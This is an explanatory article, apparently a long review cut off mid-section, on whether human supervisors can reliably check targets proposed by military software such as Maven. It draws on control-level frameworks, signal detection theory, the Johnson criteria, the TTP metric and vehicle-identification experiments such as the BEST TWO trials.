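# Whether human supervisors can meaningfully check target identifications proposed by machines

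## How a machine proposes a target and what the human check is for

Target identification is the step in military targeting where armed forces establish what an object is, or who a person is, before they attack. For most of the last century people did this work themselves, using photographs, intercepted messages, informants and what they saw through a sight. Software now does a growing share of it. A program searches images or records and proposes an object or a person as a possible target to a human supervisor, who must approve or refuse the proposal before anyone uses force.

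A program that proposes targets is a decision-support system. It gathers, sorts or ranks information and makes proposals, but it does not fire. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, contrast it with an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets with no human step in between. If an autonomous weapon classes a civilian as a fighter, it attacks the civilian, whereas the same error by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. How much protection this human step gives depends on whether the person can notice the error.

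Every US combatant command now uses one such system, the Maven Smart System, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). NATO (2026) announced that its version had reached full technical capability that June. Much of the system's appeal is that it helps militaries handle more data than analysts can review. In *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, an executive of the satellite company Maxar estimates that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images.

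### From sensor to strike

The process starts with a sensor, such as a drone camera, satellite or radar, or with a database, such as a store of intercepted calls. According to CSIS, Maven drew on 179 data sources in US Central Command in 2024.

A program then analyses the data. *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition*, by the US Army researchers Ratches, Walters and colleagues (1997), divides this work for images into four steps of increasing difficulty. Detection means separating an object from the background. Classification means telling, say, a tracked vehicle from a wheeled one, and recognition means telling whether the tracked vehicle is a tank, a personnel carrier or a self-propelled gun. Identification means naming the exact type, as in telling a Ford from a Chevrolet. Many writers treat classification as part of recognition and count three steps.

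Programs of the 1980s flagged a patch of the image that stood out from its surroundings, traced its outline, measured features such as perimeter and height-to-length ratio, and compared them with those of known targets. Engineers chose the features by intuition, and in government tests recognition was little better than guessing. Modern computer-vision models learn their own features from labelled examples. They perform far better, but a supervisor can no longer easily find out which features produced a given label.

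The machine displays an image with an object annotated, and a person confirms that the annotation is right. Ratches and colleagues called this aided target recognition. The Maven display works similarly. A yellow box appears around a possible target in satellite or drone video. The user selects it, compares the aircraft or other weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack, and watches the effect through the same kinds of sensor.

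The last step before a strike can be very short. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports an example from representatives of Palantir, the company behind Maven's software. The software sends a message over Link 16, a military data network, to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm by releasing the missile. This is formally a further human approval, but it is a further check only if the pilot has information besides the message.

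Approval may also come well before the strike. Blanchard and Bruun divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and drawing up lists, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. A human may have days to check a target that software proposes while analysts are still compiling lists, but only minutes to check one proposed during the mission. A longer interval also gives the target more time to change, so a building that held a command post when an analyst approved it may hold families by the time the bomb falls.

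### Labels on images and inferences from records

When a machine labels an object in a picture, the supervisor can look inside the yellow box around it and judge whether it is a rocket launcher or a farm trailer. The picture may be too poor to settle the question, but it is the right kind of evidence because the label describes something visible.

Other proposals rely on records instead of a picture, and a program infers from them that a person probably belongs to an armed group. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes one such method, called positive-unlabelled learning. Its account draws on a 2023 presentation by an Israeli intelligence officer about a tool that the organisation believes is Lavender or a closely related tool. The military labels a set of people it already suspects and leaves everyone else in the population unlabelled. An algorithm finds traits that the suspects share, then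 scores the rest of the population on those traits. According to press reports, officers set the score above which a person may count as a target.

Two weaknesses follow from that design. The training data contain no confirmed non-members, so the developers cannot directly count how often the program wrongly flags one. The traits it looks for can also be innocent. A book by the then head of the officer's unit lists being in a chat group with a suspected militant, and frequently changing phone or address, as possible grounds for suspicion, but families displaced by war also change phones and addresses often.

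The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute the broader account. According to the IDF (2024), Lavender is a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and a person's presence in it can never be the sole ground for an attack. On either account, sharper video would not help a supervisor much in checking this kind of proposal, because even perfect footage of a man walking into a house does not show whether he is a member of an armed group. Any evidence of membership would be in the intelligence files.

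*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) points out that proposals drawn from records also require two separate judgements. A soldier who meets an enemy in uniform needs only to judge whether that person belongs to the other side's forces. When software names someone from a database, a supervisor must confirm that the named person belongs to the armed group and, later, that the person at the chosen location is the one named. Either judgement can be wrong even when the other is right. Human Rights Watch gives the example of phone tracking, where a phone may have changed hands and its estimated position may be too rough for a precise strike.

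### When a proposal is wrong in law

A correct label does not make a lawful target. A program may rightly call a vehicle a truck without anyone knowing whether it carries shells or flour. The law of armed conflict supplies the categories that matter, most of them in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977:

- A *military objective* is an object that by its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time.
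- A *combatant* is a member of the armed forces of a party to the conflict, other than medical staff and chaplains.
- A *civilian* is anyone who does not belong to those forces, and in case of doubt the law presumes that a person is a civilian.
- A civilian *takes a direct part in hostilities* by carrying out specific acts meant to harm one side in support of the other, such as firing on its troops, and loses protection from attack for as long as those acts last.

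Members of non-state armed groups do not fit neatly into these categories. IDF procedures permit attacks on members of an organised armed group and on people who take a direct part in hostilities, so an inference that someone is a member can weigh heavily in a decision to attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.

### How much the person decides

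"A human in the loop" covers several quite different arrangements. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, sorts them into five levels, adapted from research on how people supervise machinery. The table follows the slightly altered version in Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control Over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*

| Level | What the program does | What the person does |
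|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plays no part in choosing targets | Selects the target and starts the attack |
| 2 | Suggests several targets | Chooses which to attack |
| 3 | Selects a target | Must approve before the attack |
| 4 | Selects and attacks targets | Watches, and can override or abort |
| 5 | Selects and attacks according to goals set beforehand | Takes no further part |

The question of whether a supervisor can check a proposal arises at levels 2 and 3, where nothing happens until a person acts. At level 4 the proposal goes ahead unless a person intervenes, so a supervisor who is distracted, unsure or slow has in effect consented.

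The boundaries between levels are less firm than they look in the table. A level 2 system that ranks its suggestions can move closer to level 3 because, as Sharkey warns, a hurried operator will tend to choose the top one. A change of setting can also move a system between levels. In Blanchard and Bruun's example, the operator of the American Patriot air-defence missile decides whether to fire in manual mode, but the system engages on its own in "auto-fire".

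Sharkey rejects level 3 outright because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Amoroso and Tamburrini would permit it as an exception, for example against targets that people chose at the planning stage. Their disagreement is largely over a factual question, how well people examine a machine's choice when they are asked to approve it.

### What a check needs in order to catch errors

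Amoroso and Tamburrini give human control three purposes: to stop malfunctions from killing civilians, to leave someone accountable, and to ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about life and death. The International Committee of the Red Cross likewise insists that people, not systems, must determine whether an attack is lawful. Only the first purpose, the fail-safe, requires the supervisor to be good at spotting mistakes. A supervisor who approves everything might still take the blame afterwards.

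Armies adopt target-identification software partly because people are too slow or too error-prone, yet they appoint those same people to oversee it. Sterz and colleagues (2024) observe this pattern in AI generally in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that putting a person in front of a machine can create a false sense of security, and that intervention sometimes makes matters worse. Pilots of the US Navy's F/A-18, for example, keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer controls the aircraft more safely. This objection is serious, but it doesn't show that a human check is useless. A supervisor who is less accurate than the machine overall can still catch some of its errors if the two make mistakes on different cases.

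For a human check to work, the supervisor must be able to tell right proposals from wrong ones, judge them on evidence that does not merely repeat the machine's, and have the time and authority to refuse them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives similar requirements for oversight of any AI system. Overseers must have relevant information, notice and interpret it correctly, and be able to intervene effectively under the circumstances.

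A supervisor's ability to tell a correct identification from an incorrect one depends partly on skill and partly on what the data contain. If a tank and a bus produce the same dozen bright pixels, training will not help the supervisor tell them apart.

A supervisor also needs evidence that the machine did not use, though this need is easier to overlook. Suppose an informant has named the wrong man, and a program uses the informant's report to raise that man's score. A supervisor who opens the file finds the same report, and the score looks well founded. This is a common-source error, a mistake that the supervisor cannot catch because supervisor and machine rely on the same faulty data. Amoroso and Tamburrini want operators to have access to the sources that a system uses. Such access helps operators catch bad inferences, as when a program has misread an accurate photograph, but it does not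 help them catch a bad source. IDF procedures direct the analyst to examine a suggestion in light of its sources and, where relevant, additional information. The protection this gives depends heavily on how often analysts find the additional information relevant.

Time is the condition that commanders control most directly. According to CSIS, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds or less. Working without a break, one supervisor would have had under a minute and a half for each target, and ten dividing the targets among them would have had about fourteen minutes for each. The true figure depends on how many people shared the work and how many targets analysts had vetted beforehand. Wolf notes that with the same number of operators, more time for each proposal means fewer targets. Authority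 also matters, and Gaube and colleagues add willingness, because a person with the formal power to refuse may be reluctant to use it.

### Measuring how well a check works

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that began with problems such as hearing a faint tone in noise, provides the measures. For example, a mushroom picker uses a phone app to identify mushrooms. The app has labelled 100 mushrooms as chanterelles, and the picker inspects each one and keeps it or throws it away. Ninety are chanterelles and ten are a poisonous lookalike, so the base rate, the share of proposals that are wrong, is 10 per cent.

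Keeping a real chanterelle is a hit, and throwing one away is a miss. Keeping a lookalike is a false alarm, and throwing one away is a correct rejection. In targeting, a false alarm is the approval of a wrong proposal. (Some researchers count the other way round. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, study people who look for a system's inaccurate outputs, so that the error itself is the thing to detect.)

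Say the picker keeps 81 of the 90 chanterelles and 3 of the 10 lookalikes, a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 30 per cent. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the picker separates the two kinds. The formula, as in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Here d′ is 1.28 − (−0.52), or about 1.8. A picker who merely guessed would keep both kinds at the same rate and score zero.

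If the picker grows nervous and keeps only mushrooms that look exactly right, they keep 63 of the chanterelles and 1 of the lookalikes. The rates fall to 70 and 10 per cent, but d′ is still about 1.8 because the picker is no better at telling mushrooms apart. Only the criterion has changed, which is the amount of evidence the picker demands before keeping a mushroom. The picker avoids two more poisonous mushrooms but throws away 18 more good ones. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, therefore warn against judging performance by hit rate alone, since it can change with either the criterion or the ability to discriminate. For example, a supervisor who approves everything has a perfect hit rate, even if they can't tell targets from non-targets.

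The base rate, here the share of the app's labels that are wrong, matters as much as the picker's skill. With the first picker's rates, 3 of the 84 mushrooms in the basket are poisonous, or under 4 per cent. If half of the app's labels were wrong, the same picker would carry home 15 poisonous mushrooms out of 60, or 25 per cent. With a very accurate app, the problem is mistaken rejections. If only one label in 100 is wrong, the picker throws away about fourteen good mushrooms for every bad one caught, and anyone who learned this would be tempted to stop rejecting any.

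## What a sensor image allows a person to identify

Since the 1950s, military engineers have tried to predict when an image holds too little detail for even a skilled observer to identify what it shows. They began because they needed to know how good a night sight had to be. They usually express this limit as the distance beyond which people can no longer identify what they see.

### Line pairs across the target

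John Johnson, a scientist at the US Army's night-vision laboratory, published the best-known method in 1958. Observers looked at scale models of military vehicles through image intensifiers, devices that amplify faint light. As Leachtenauer (2003) recounts in *Resolution requirements and the Johnson criteria revisited*, Johnson increased the distance until an observer could only just identify the target (as an M-48 tank, say), recognise it as a tank, or detect it. A pattern of dark and light bars stood in the same field of view, and Johnson made the bars finer until the observer could barely make them out.

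One dark bar and the light bar next to it form a line pair, or cycle. Johnson counted how many of the finest visible line pairs would fit across the target's smaller dimension, usually its height. For a 50 per cent chance of success, observers needed about 1 line pair for detection, 4 for recognition and 6.4 for identification. These are averages over different targets, and the figure for identification varied by about 1.5 either way. A line pair takes up roughly two rows of pixels, so a tank that people can identify half the time may be only 13 pixels high.

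Later work at the laboratory added a curve for other chances of success:

P = r^E / (1 + r^E), with r = N/N50 and E = 2.7 + 0.7r.

N is the number of line pairs that the sensor resolves across the target, and N50 is the number needed for 50 per cent success. When N equals N50, r is 1 and P is one half. Reaching 90 per cent success takes 1.75 times N50. The ends of the curve are less certain than its middle because engineers have used several values for the exponent. With an exponent of 1.73, reaching 90 per cent takes 3.56 times N50.

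A milliradian is the angle that one metre covers at a distance of one kilometre, so a vehicle 2.3 metres high covers 1.15 milliradians at 2 km. A sensor that resolves 6 cycles, or line pairs, per milliradian gives 6.9 line pairs across the vehicle. For identification, r is then 6.9/6.4, or 1.08, E is 3.45, and P, the probability of identification, is 56 per cent. Doubling the distance to 4 km halves the line pairs and lowers P to 13 per cent.

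| Distance | Line pairs across the vehicle | Detection | Recognition | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 13.8 | over 99% | over 99% | 96% |
| 2 km | 6.9 | over 99% | 89% | 56% |
| 4 km | 3.45 | over 99% | 38% | 13% |
| 8 km | 1.7 | 89% | 7% | 2% |

The example ignores contrast and atmospheric loss. It assumes a vehicle that stands out clearly from its background in perfectly clear air.

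### Why the US Army replaced the criteria

Johnson's method describes a sensor by a single number, the finest pattern that an observer can see through it. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs (2004), in *The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) Metric*, call this a fundamental flaw. Two sensors may have the same limit even though one shows coarser detail much more faintly, and this difference matters because real scenes consist largely of faint differences between greys. In a digital camera, the limit also depends more on the spacing of the pixels than on the quality of the picture, so the method generally predicts shorter ranges than people achieve. It cannot account for software that sharpens edges, and it overestimates how well people perform with noisy images.

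The replacement starts from the contrast threshold function (CTF). For each fineness of pattern, this gives the faintest contrast that a person can see through a particular sensor and display. The data on eyesight come from experiments in which an observer looks at two fields, one blank and one with faint stripes, and has to say which has the stripes. The metric compares the target's contrast with the threshold at every fineness where the target is above it, and adds up the results:

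TTP = ∫ √(C / CTF(ξ)) dξ.

Here C is the target's contrast as it reaches the sensor, and ξ is spatial frequency, the number of line pairs per milliradian. Johnson's method counts each visible frequency equally, while the new metric gives a frequency at which the contrast is four times the threshold twice the weight of one at which the contrast just reaches the threshold. Multiplying the result by the target's size (the square root of its visible area) and dividing by the distance gives the number of resolved cycles on the target. A curve of the same shape as before, with an exponent that rises more slowly, converts this number into a probability.

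V50 takes the place of N50. It is the number of resolved cycles at which trained observers succeed half the time, after a correction for lucky guesses, so it measures how hard the task is. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs put it at 2 for detecting a vehicle in an uncluttered thermal image and 4.6 with moderate clutter. Telling tanks, trucks and armoured personnel carriers apart takes 14.5, and identifying one of twelve tracked vehicles takes 23.3. When the researchers removed three vehicles that resembled others in the set, the last figure fell to 20. (V50 values are not comparable with Johnson's numbers, because the new metric typically runs about 2.7 times higher for the same image.)

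V50 comes from experiments, or from expert comparison with tasks that researchers have already tested, and cannot be calculated from the image alone. The distance at which a supervisor can identify a particular tank therefore has no fixed value until someone lists what else the object might be. Over a town, that list includes buses and delivery vans.

Vollmerhausen and Jacobs tested the metric on visible and thermal images with varying amounts of blur, noise, sharpening and pixel spacing, and report that it predicted performance well where Johnson's criteria failed. For groups of similar vehicles, the predicted probabilities were off by less than 0.05 on average. One test simulated a detector whose light-sensitive spots covered only 0.16 per cent of its surface. The vehicles looked badly distorted, yet range fell by only 27 per cent, and the model could predict this loss. The look of an image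 is evidently a poor guide to how well people can use it. However, the developers ran these tests themselves, and their model predicts an average over ten to twenty observers and a whole set of vehicles, not the chance that one supervisor is right about one image.

In the same experiments, the average score of a group of twenty observers levelled off at about 90 per cent, even at close range. The remaining errors did not correlate with image quality, training or apparent motivation. The standard model excludes these errors because it is meant for comparing sensors, and its developers did not know whether the same error rate occurs in the field. If it does, supervisors would still misidentify about one in ten clear images, even with a better camera.

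### The BEST TWO trials

*History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2015) points to a lack of testing and modelling of how people differ. One of the more detailed sets of human data comes from BEST TWO, a NATO field trial at Mourmelon in north-eastern France in the summer of 1990. Vehicles drove one at a time along two tracks towards a thermal camera, which forms its picture from heat, from 4 km away to about 1 km. They included two types of tank, three types of armoured personnel carrier and one type of truck, and some had thermal camouflage. Their drivers warmed them up beforehand, and the weather stayed hot and dry.

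Valeton and Bijl (1994), in *Target Acquisition*, showed the recordings to eight students and seven soldiers after four to five hours of training. Each clip lasted five seconds, and the observer had to press one of six keys to name the vehicle. The right key counted as an identification, and any key for the same class of vehicle counted as a recognition. Students and soldiers did equally well. Observers had to identify at least 70 per cent and recognise at least 90 per cent of the vehicles at the shortest distances, and the researchers dropped the four of the fifteen who did not. In a second experiment, only four of seven new observers passed. The published scores therefore come from people who had already shown an aptitude for the task.

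Scores still varied widely. Observers could identify one vehicle on the right-hand track out to 3,500 metres. Another became difficult beyond 1,500 metres, and by 2,500 metres they were guessing. On the left-hand track, the first vehicle was nearly impossible to identify at 2,000 metres, easy at 2,400, very hard between 2,600 and 3,000, and easy again at 3,900. The difficulty changed because the ground behind the vehicle sometimes matched its temperature and sometimes did not.

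In *Target Acquisition*, Valeton and Bijl (1995) compared the recognition scores with a US Army model that uses Johnson's criteria. People did much better than the model predicted. At 4 km, average recognition was about 50 per cent, while the model predicted less than 10 per cent. People recognised vehicles at 1.8 times the predicted distance on average, but the ratio ranged from 0.9 to 3.6 in individual cases. A version of the model that used the target's width as well as its height reduced the average ratio to about 1.3, but the scatter stayed the same.

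Some of the surplus at long range must be luck. Three of the six keys stood for personnel carriers and two for tanks, so someone pressing keys at random would choose the right class about 39 per cent of the time if all six vehicles appeared equally often.

The order of the clips also mattered. In one condition vehicles appeared at random distances, and in another observers followed a single vehicle as it came closer. Against difficult backgrounds, scores were much steadier in the second condition, because observers usually kept the answer they had reached when the vehicle was at an earlier, clearer position. A supervisor who receives a proposal with one still frame is like an observer in the first condition. A display that can replay how the object got there gives the supervisor some of the advantage observers had in the second.

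Overall scores were similar in the morning, afternoon and early night. Movement towards the camera made little difference to recognition or identification, though Valeton and Bijl expect motion to help detection a great deal. Thermal camouflage made almost no difference for two of the three vehicles that carried it, probably because it covered hot spots that were not visible from the front. Observers usually recognised the third vehicle out to 3,500 metres when it was uncovered, but with camouflage, recognition broke down at about 2,000 metres.

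Besides naming the vehicle, observers had to state whether they would report an identification, a recognition or only a detection. This brings the experiment closer to a supervisor's work, since a supervisor may also wait. When observers first felt sure enough to identify an approaching vehicle, they were right 80 per cent of the time. Their first recognitions were right 75 per cent of the time. Accuracy hardly varied with distance, which suggests that people wait to report until they find the risk of error acceptable.

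That level differed greatly between people. Accuracy on first recognitions ranged from 55 to 97 per cent and did not correlate with skill. It varied because people required different amounts of evidence before answering. Soldiers required less than students, and their first recognitions were right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for students. In some runs, observers could identify vehicles more than twice as far away when they had to give an answer as when they were free to hold back. A commander can therefore get earlier answers from the same people by asking for them, but more of those answers will be wrong. Even with only six familiar vehicles to choose from and excellent weather, one in five of the identifications these observers volunteered was wrong.

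### Waveband, angle and weather

Cameras for visible and near-infrared light record what a scene reflects, so they need sunlight, moonlight or at least starlight. As the light fades, the camera amplifies a weaker signal and the picture becomes grainy. Thermal cameras work in complete darkness but depend on differences in temperature. A tank that has just been driving shows hot wheels and a hot engine, while a cooled one may almost disappear. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs calculate image quality the same way for both kinds of camera, but note that untrained people find thermal images very difficult to interpret. Leachtenauer cites a study of the same twelve vehicles in both bands, in which the results differed substantially relative to Johnson's criteria. An identification range measured with one kind of camera may therefore be wrong for the other.

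A second waveband helps most when a vehicle blends into its surroundings in the first. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs describe a military paint that closely matches gravel and soil up to a wavelength of about 1.2 microns, and sand beyond that, but looks quite different from dead grass at every wavelength they plot. Fused imagery, which merges two bands into one picture, can make such a vehicle stand out, but it cannot supply fine detail that neither camera resolved.

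Imaging radar provides its own illumination and works through cloud and at night. Its images show how strongly surfaces reflect radio waves, so a vehicle tends to appear as a cluster of bright points instead of a familiar outline. Johnson's numbers come from optical devices, and there is no reason to expect them to hold for radar.

Most research on identification used vehicles seen from the side or at a slant, whereas satellites and many drones look down. Leachtenauer reviewed studies that counted television lines, of which about two make a line pair. Performance levelled off at 7 lines for side-view silhouettes and at 10 for photographs taken at a slant. From directly above, tanks needed 30 lines, and trucks and engineering vehicles at least 45. The studies used different vehicles and different standards of success, so the angle does not explain the whole difference. But it probably matters,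 because a viewer can identify most vehicles from the side by their outline, while from above the viewer has to rely on smaller and fainter details inside the outline.

Leachtenauer concludes that an object's overall size matters less than the size of the feature that distinguishes it from other objects, and that this feature needs to span one or two line pairs. Suppose two vehicles 2.3 metres high differ only in a hatch 30 centimetres wide. An image would need between 8 and 15 line pairs across the whole vehicle for a person to tell them apart. Two vehicles with very different shapes might need only three or four.

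Bad weather makes the effect of distance worse. Haze removes a fixed share of the remaining contrast with each kilometre. If 70 per cent gets through each kilometre, a target keeps 49 per cent of its contrast at 2 km and 24 per cent at 4 km. Doubling the distance would by itself halve the resolved cycles. With the loss of contrast as well, the TTP formula gives at most about 35 per cent of the number at 2 km. BEST TWO could not measure this effect because the air at Mourmelon was clear. Clutter can matter even more, since Vollmerhausen and Jacobs estimate that it can change the range at which people find a target by a factor of four.

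Video compression saves bandwidth largely by discarding fine, faint detail, which views from above depend on. If the software runs on the drone, the supervisor may therefore receive a less detailed image over the data link than the software analysed. A slow scan rate mainly affects moving targets. A vehicle travelling at 20 km/h covers 5.6 metres in a second, so if the picture refreshes once a second, the vehicle may have left the box the software drew around it.

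### From the laboratory to the field

Once someone has found a vehicle, observers seem to identify it about as well in the field as in the laboratory. During BEST TWO, one observer used the thermal camera on site, and several others later did the same task with the tapes. Valeton and Bijl report no significant differences, although a single observer is a weak basis for comparison. Soldiers watching live at short range identified 75 per cent of the vehicles and recognised 95 per cent. A separate analysis of field reports found that about 80 per cent of first reports were right, whatever the distance.

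Observers could always find the target easily in the laboratory, but searching is harder in the field. In one short field test, vehicles were hidden among trees and bushes along a ridge about 2 km away. Observers with thermal imagers found only about half of them, and half of the observers' reports were false alarms. Armies want software to help search images because observers make errors like these.

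The experiments also differ from a supervisor's task because every clip showed one of six known military vehicles. Observers never saw a combine harvester or an empty road inside the box. The scores therefore measure how well people tell military vehicles apart, but provide little evidence of how well they reject a proposal when the object is not military.

### Proposals from beyond identification range

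Detection requires far fewer line pairs than identification, so a machine can flag an object at a distance where no supervisor could reliably confirm its type from the same image. In the earlier example, the chance of detecting an object is 50 per cent at 13.8 km, while the chance of identifying it is 50 per cent at just under 2.2 km. On open ground, a sensor that searches out to 13.8 km covers about 41 times the area in which a person would have at least a 50 per cent chance of identifying an object.

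People may do better than Johnson's criteria predict, as they did in the trials in France. Those trials did not test identification, but if the factor of 1.8 held for it too, the chance of identifying the vehicle at 4 km would rise from 13 to about 47 per cent. At 8 km it would still be only about 10 per cent. Better eyesight or a better sensor extends the range at which people can identify a vehicle, but beyond that range they still can't do so reliably.

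Soldiers already zoom in to check possible targets. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs describe observers who notice something in a wide view, switch to a narrow, magnified one, usually find that it is not a target, and go back to searching. In their experiments an observer typically switched three times before finding a target, even with a good sensor and many targets present. A supervisor can likewise treat a machine's identification of a distant object as a reason to look more closely. With a lens that has four times the resolution, identification at 4 km rises from 13 to 96 per cent, the table's figure for 1 km. Enlarging the same pixels on the screen adds no detail, although it helps if the picture was too small for the eye to see all the detail in it.

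Whether a machine classifier can name an object that a person cannot depends on what limits the person. If the problem is faint contrast, the machine may succeed because it works directly on the sensor's numbers, not on a displayed image. Pilots flying at night, for example, dim their displays to preserve their night vision, and at that brightness the eye can no longer separate similar greys. Dimming the display doesn't affect software, which can also combine many noisy frames.

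If an image is blurred or has too few pixels, the detail is missing for both the person and the machine. A classifier can still label the object, and may do so more accurately than a person, because it has learned which vehicles are common or where they tend to park. The supervisor then cannot confirm the label from the image and can only rely on how often the machine has been right before. To measure this, testers need distant images of objects, including harmless ones, whose identity they know from a closer look. They also need many different backgrounds, since at Mourmelon a few hundred metres along the track could make the difference between a vehicle that was easy to identify and one that was impossible to identify.

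## How well people tell similar vehicles and aircraft apart

Even a detailed image can leave a person unsure which of two similar vehicles it shows. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs found that people needed less detail to identify a vehicle when three lookalikes were removed from the set. People often confuse certain pairs and rarely confuse others, so a supervisor who is reliable on most proposals may be close to guessing on a few.

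### The parts that distinguish one vehicle from another

According to a theory the psychologist Irving Biederman published in 1987, people recognise an object mainly from its parts and how they fit together. They rely on properties that survive a change of viewpoint, such as whether an edge is straight or curved and whether two edges run parallel. This would explain why a round table is easy to tell from a square one, an example from *Subordinate-level object classification reexamined* (Biederman, Subramaniam and colleagues, 1999). Length and proportions are less reliable because they change in the image as the object turns. Two armoured vehicles of the same class may share all their large parts and differ only in proportions or a small fitting.

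O'Kane (1997), in *An Account of Object Identification Confusions*, worked with Biederman and two others to turn this idea into a measure of similarity. *Effects of TEL Confusers on Operator Target Acquisition Performance with SAR Imagery* (See, Schneider and Kuperman, 1998) describes the procedure. O'Kane's team took clear, close-range thermal images of 15 American and Russian military vehicles, listed the features a viewer could easily see, and arranged the vehicles in a tree. The first fork separated wheeled vehicles from tracked ones, and later forks depended on features such as a gun or a cargo bed. The number of forks between two vehicles measured how different they were. The Russian UAZ-469 and the American M151, both light utility vehicles, were one fork apart because only the doors on the cab distinguished them. The UAZ-469 and the T-62 tank were nine forks apart.

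Eighteen tank gunners then looked at thermal images that varied in distance, noise and angle. They could name the vehicle or, if unsure, say only that it was a tank, a personnel carrier or a truck. The names they gave were right 55 per cent of the time. Pairs of vehicles one step apart in the tree accounted for a quarter of the mix-ups, and pairs nine steps apart for fewer than 5 per cent. The correlation between distance in the tree and the rate of confusion was −0.88, although the team had built the tree without knowing which vehicles people confused. In a second experiment, observers had to name every vehicle, and again most errors were between vehicles within three steps of each other.

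A score of 55 per cent is low for professional gunners who were allowed to answer just "tank". People in the French field trials scored 80 per cent, but they chose from six vehicles instead of fifteen and saw different images.

In O'Kane's second experiment, the visibility of the two most telling features correlated at 0.74 with the share of correct answers. Adding range, size, noise and angle to the prediction raised the correlation only to 0.79. Distance and noise probably reduce accuracy mainly by hiding those features.

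Viewing angle can also make similar targets hard to tell apart. See and colleagues describe a 1976 experiment in which observers watched model ships on a television screen and had to tell merchant ships from warships. At a simulated distance of 26 km, they recognised 80 per cent of ships seen broadside but only about 10 per cent of ships pointing almost straight at the camera. Those ships had to come within 8 km before observers recognised 80 per cent of them. The effect is smaller but still large for land vehicles at closer range. In Dyer and O'Kane's *CVIPlus*, a study of a US Army training program for thermal sights, soldiers at an early stage of practice identified 83 per cent of vehicles from the side and 60 per cent from the front or rear.

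People can also mistake one vehicle for another more often than the reverse. Birkmire, Karsh and colleagues (1991), in *Perceptibility of Military Vehicle Silhouettes*, showed 32 soldiers the side-on outlines of eight vehicles through varying amounts of visual noise, having dropped ten others who could not learn the eight names. When the Abrams tank appeared, soldiers gave the right name much more often than any wrong one. When an experimental tracked vehicle called the Concept appeared, they called it an Abrams or a Bradley about as often as they used its own name. The Concept shared most of its features with those two, whereas the Abrams shared a few with each of the other vehicles. A supervisor could similarly be very good at confirming real tanks but poor at rejecting things that resemble them.

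Birkmire and colleagues then recorded the eye movements of 22 of the soldiers and asked them which features they had used. The soldiers' answers did not systematically match where they had looked. A supervisor who says they approved a target because they recognized the vehicle by its gun barrel may therefore be sincere, yet their explanation may not reflect how they reached the decision.

### Naming a vehicle and judging its side

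A soldier deciding whether to fire may not need a vehicle's exact name if its side is clear. Sanders and Currin (1991), in *Human recognition of infrared images II*, measured how much resolution people need to name a vehicle and to tell friend from foe. In three experiments, trained observers looked at simulated infrared images at various resolutions. Johnson's criteria did not cover friend or foe, and Johnson had used only a few vehicles. Sanders and Currin used many more, of the kinds that NATO and the Warsaw Pact would have sent against each other.

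The thresholds differ because naming a vehicle requires ruling out every alternative, while judging its side requires ruling out only the other side's vehicles. An observer who has narrowed a tank down to a T-62 or a T-72 knows that it is Soviet without knowing which model it is. If blur leaves three equally likely candidates, the observer has a one-in-three chance of naming the vehicle correctly. Calling it a foe is certain to be right if all three are hostile, but wrong one time in three if one is friendly.

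Guessing also inflates scores for naming a vehicle and for naming its side by different amounts. With twelve equally common vehicles, six on each side, a person who sees nothing will name about 8 per cent of the vehicles correctly but get the side right half the time. Guessing alone can therefore be expected to meet Johnson's usual standard of 50 per cent success when the task is to tell friend from foe. Sanders and Currin analysed their results with signal detection theory as well as simple percentages, and guessing does not inflate the theory's measure of sensitivity, d′.

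How much easier it is to judge friend or foe depends on whether the lookalikes are on the same side. Soldiers in Dyer and O'Kane's study easily told American vehicles from one another but had trouble with the foreign ones, which tended to be low and relatively cool and to look similar from front and rear. Mistaking one of these foreign vehicles for another would not change the friend-or-foe judgement. But the soldiers also confused the American M1 tank with the Soviet T-72 from the front or rear, and the American LAV with the Soviet BTR, both wheeled personnel carriers. The M151 and the UAZ-469, one step apart in O'Kane's tree, belonged to opposite sides in the Cold War.

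In some wars, knowing a vehicle's model doesn't tell you which side it belongs to. Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72, so a supervisor could identify one correctly and still need other information before approving an attack. A choice between friend and foe also omits civilian vehicles and aircraft.

### Missile launchers among cargo trucks

See and colleagues tested how well people can tell a target from confusers, which are harmless or friendly objects that look like it. The target was a Scud launcher, an eight-wheeled vehicle 13.4 metres long that carries and fires a ballistic missile. American forces had found these launchers very hard to locate in the 1991 Gulf War, partly because a crew can leave the launch site within minutes. The confuser was the M-548, a tracked American cargo carrier 5.9 metres long.

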